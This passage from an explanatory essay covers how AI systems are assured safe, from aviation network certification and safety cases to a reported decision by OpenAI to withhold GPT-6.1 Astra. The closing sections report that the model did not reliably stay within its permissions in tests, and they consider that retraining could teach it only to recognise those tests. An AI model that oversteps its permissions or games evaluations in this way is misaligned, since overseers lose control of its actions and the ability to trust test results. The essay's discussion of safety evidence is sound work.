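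Under the guidance, the developer also has to check whether the training is stable. If training the network again with slightly different data produces a very different network, a good test score may have been luck. The developer also has to estimate how much worse the network may do on new data than on the data it learned from, and test how it responds to unusual inputs. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu can be part of the evidence. Once the aircraft is in service, the operator records data to check that conditions are still as expected.

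The regulator has the developer establish most of the five conditions in advance. It deals with changing software by excluding networks that keep learning in flight, so airlines use the same network the developer tested. Most of the developer's evidence concerns the training recipe and the data, and an inspector can examine it without knowing how the network works. EASA does ask for as much explanation of a network's outputs as engineers or pilots need.

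The approach suits a network that finds a runway in a camera image, because a developer can list the conditions for a landing, even if the list is long. Nobody could write such a list for everything people ask a chatbot.

### Making the case for safety

When a system is too varied for a fixed list of requirements, its developer can instead argue that it is safe and let others challenge the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.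 OpenAI took up safety cases in its own proposal in September 2026.

A safety case for the invoice agent might claim that it cannot pay a criminal. One argument would be that it has no access to the bank, supported by evidence from the design of the accounts system and from attempts to break in. This argument would hold even if nobody knew anything about the agent's weights. Another argument would be that the agent wouldn't pay a criminal even if it could, which would need evidence from its behaviour, its training or its internal activity. Writing the arguments down shows how much the company is relying on each kind of evidence.

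A long record of safe operation can be weak evidence that a system is safe, and it can make people less inclined to look for dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had been flying for over thirty years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed a serious danger in the design, fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. An engineer who had studied the design without that assumption could have found the danger.

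### Reasons to withhold a model

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

OpenAI could make this decision on results alone, because a company doesn't need to know what caused a failure before withholding a model from the public. The decision might be wrong if the test were badly designed, as many of the coding tests were, but the company could find that out by reading what the model did. Withholding a safe model for a month also does much less damage than releasing a dangerous one.

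The earlier GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its permitted target in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. Its successor's tests may have been different or harder, but a clean record for one version was evidently a poor guide to the next. This problem does not arise in London's example of drug trials, because no manufacturer gives patients a new compound based on the old one's results.

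OpenAI will need more evidence to release the model later than it needed to withhold it. If OpenAI trains the model until it passes the tests it failed, the model might have learned to respect its limits, or only to recognise those tests. New tests that were not used in training would help to distinguish these possibilities, as would evidence from inside the model about whether it recognised the tests. Until such evidence is strong, OpenAI could still release the model for jobs in which other safeguards prevent it from doing much harm if it oversteps its limits.
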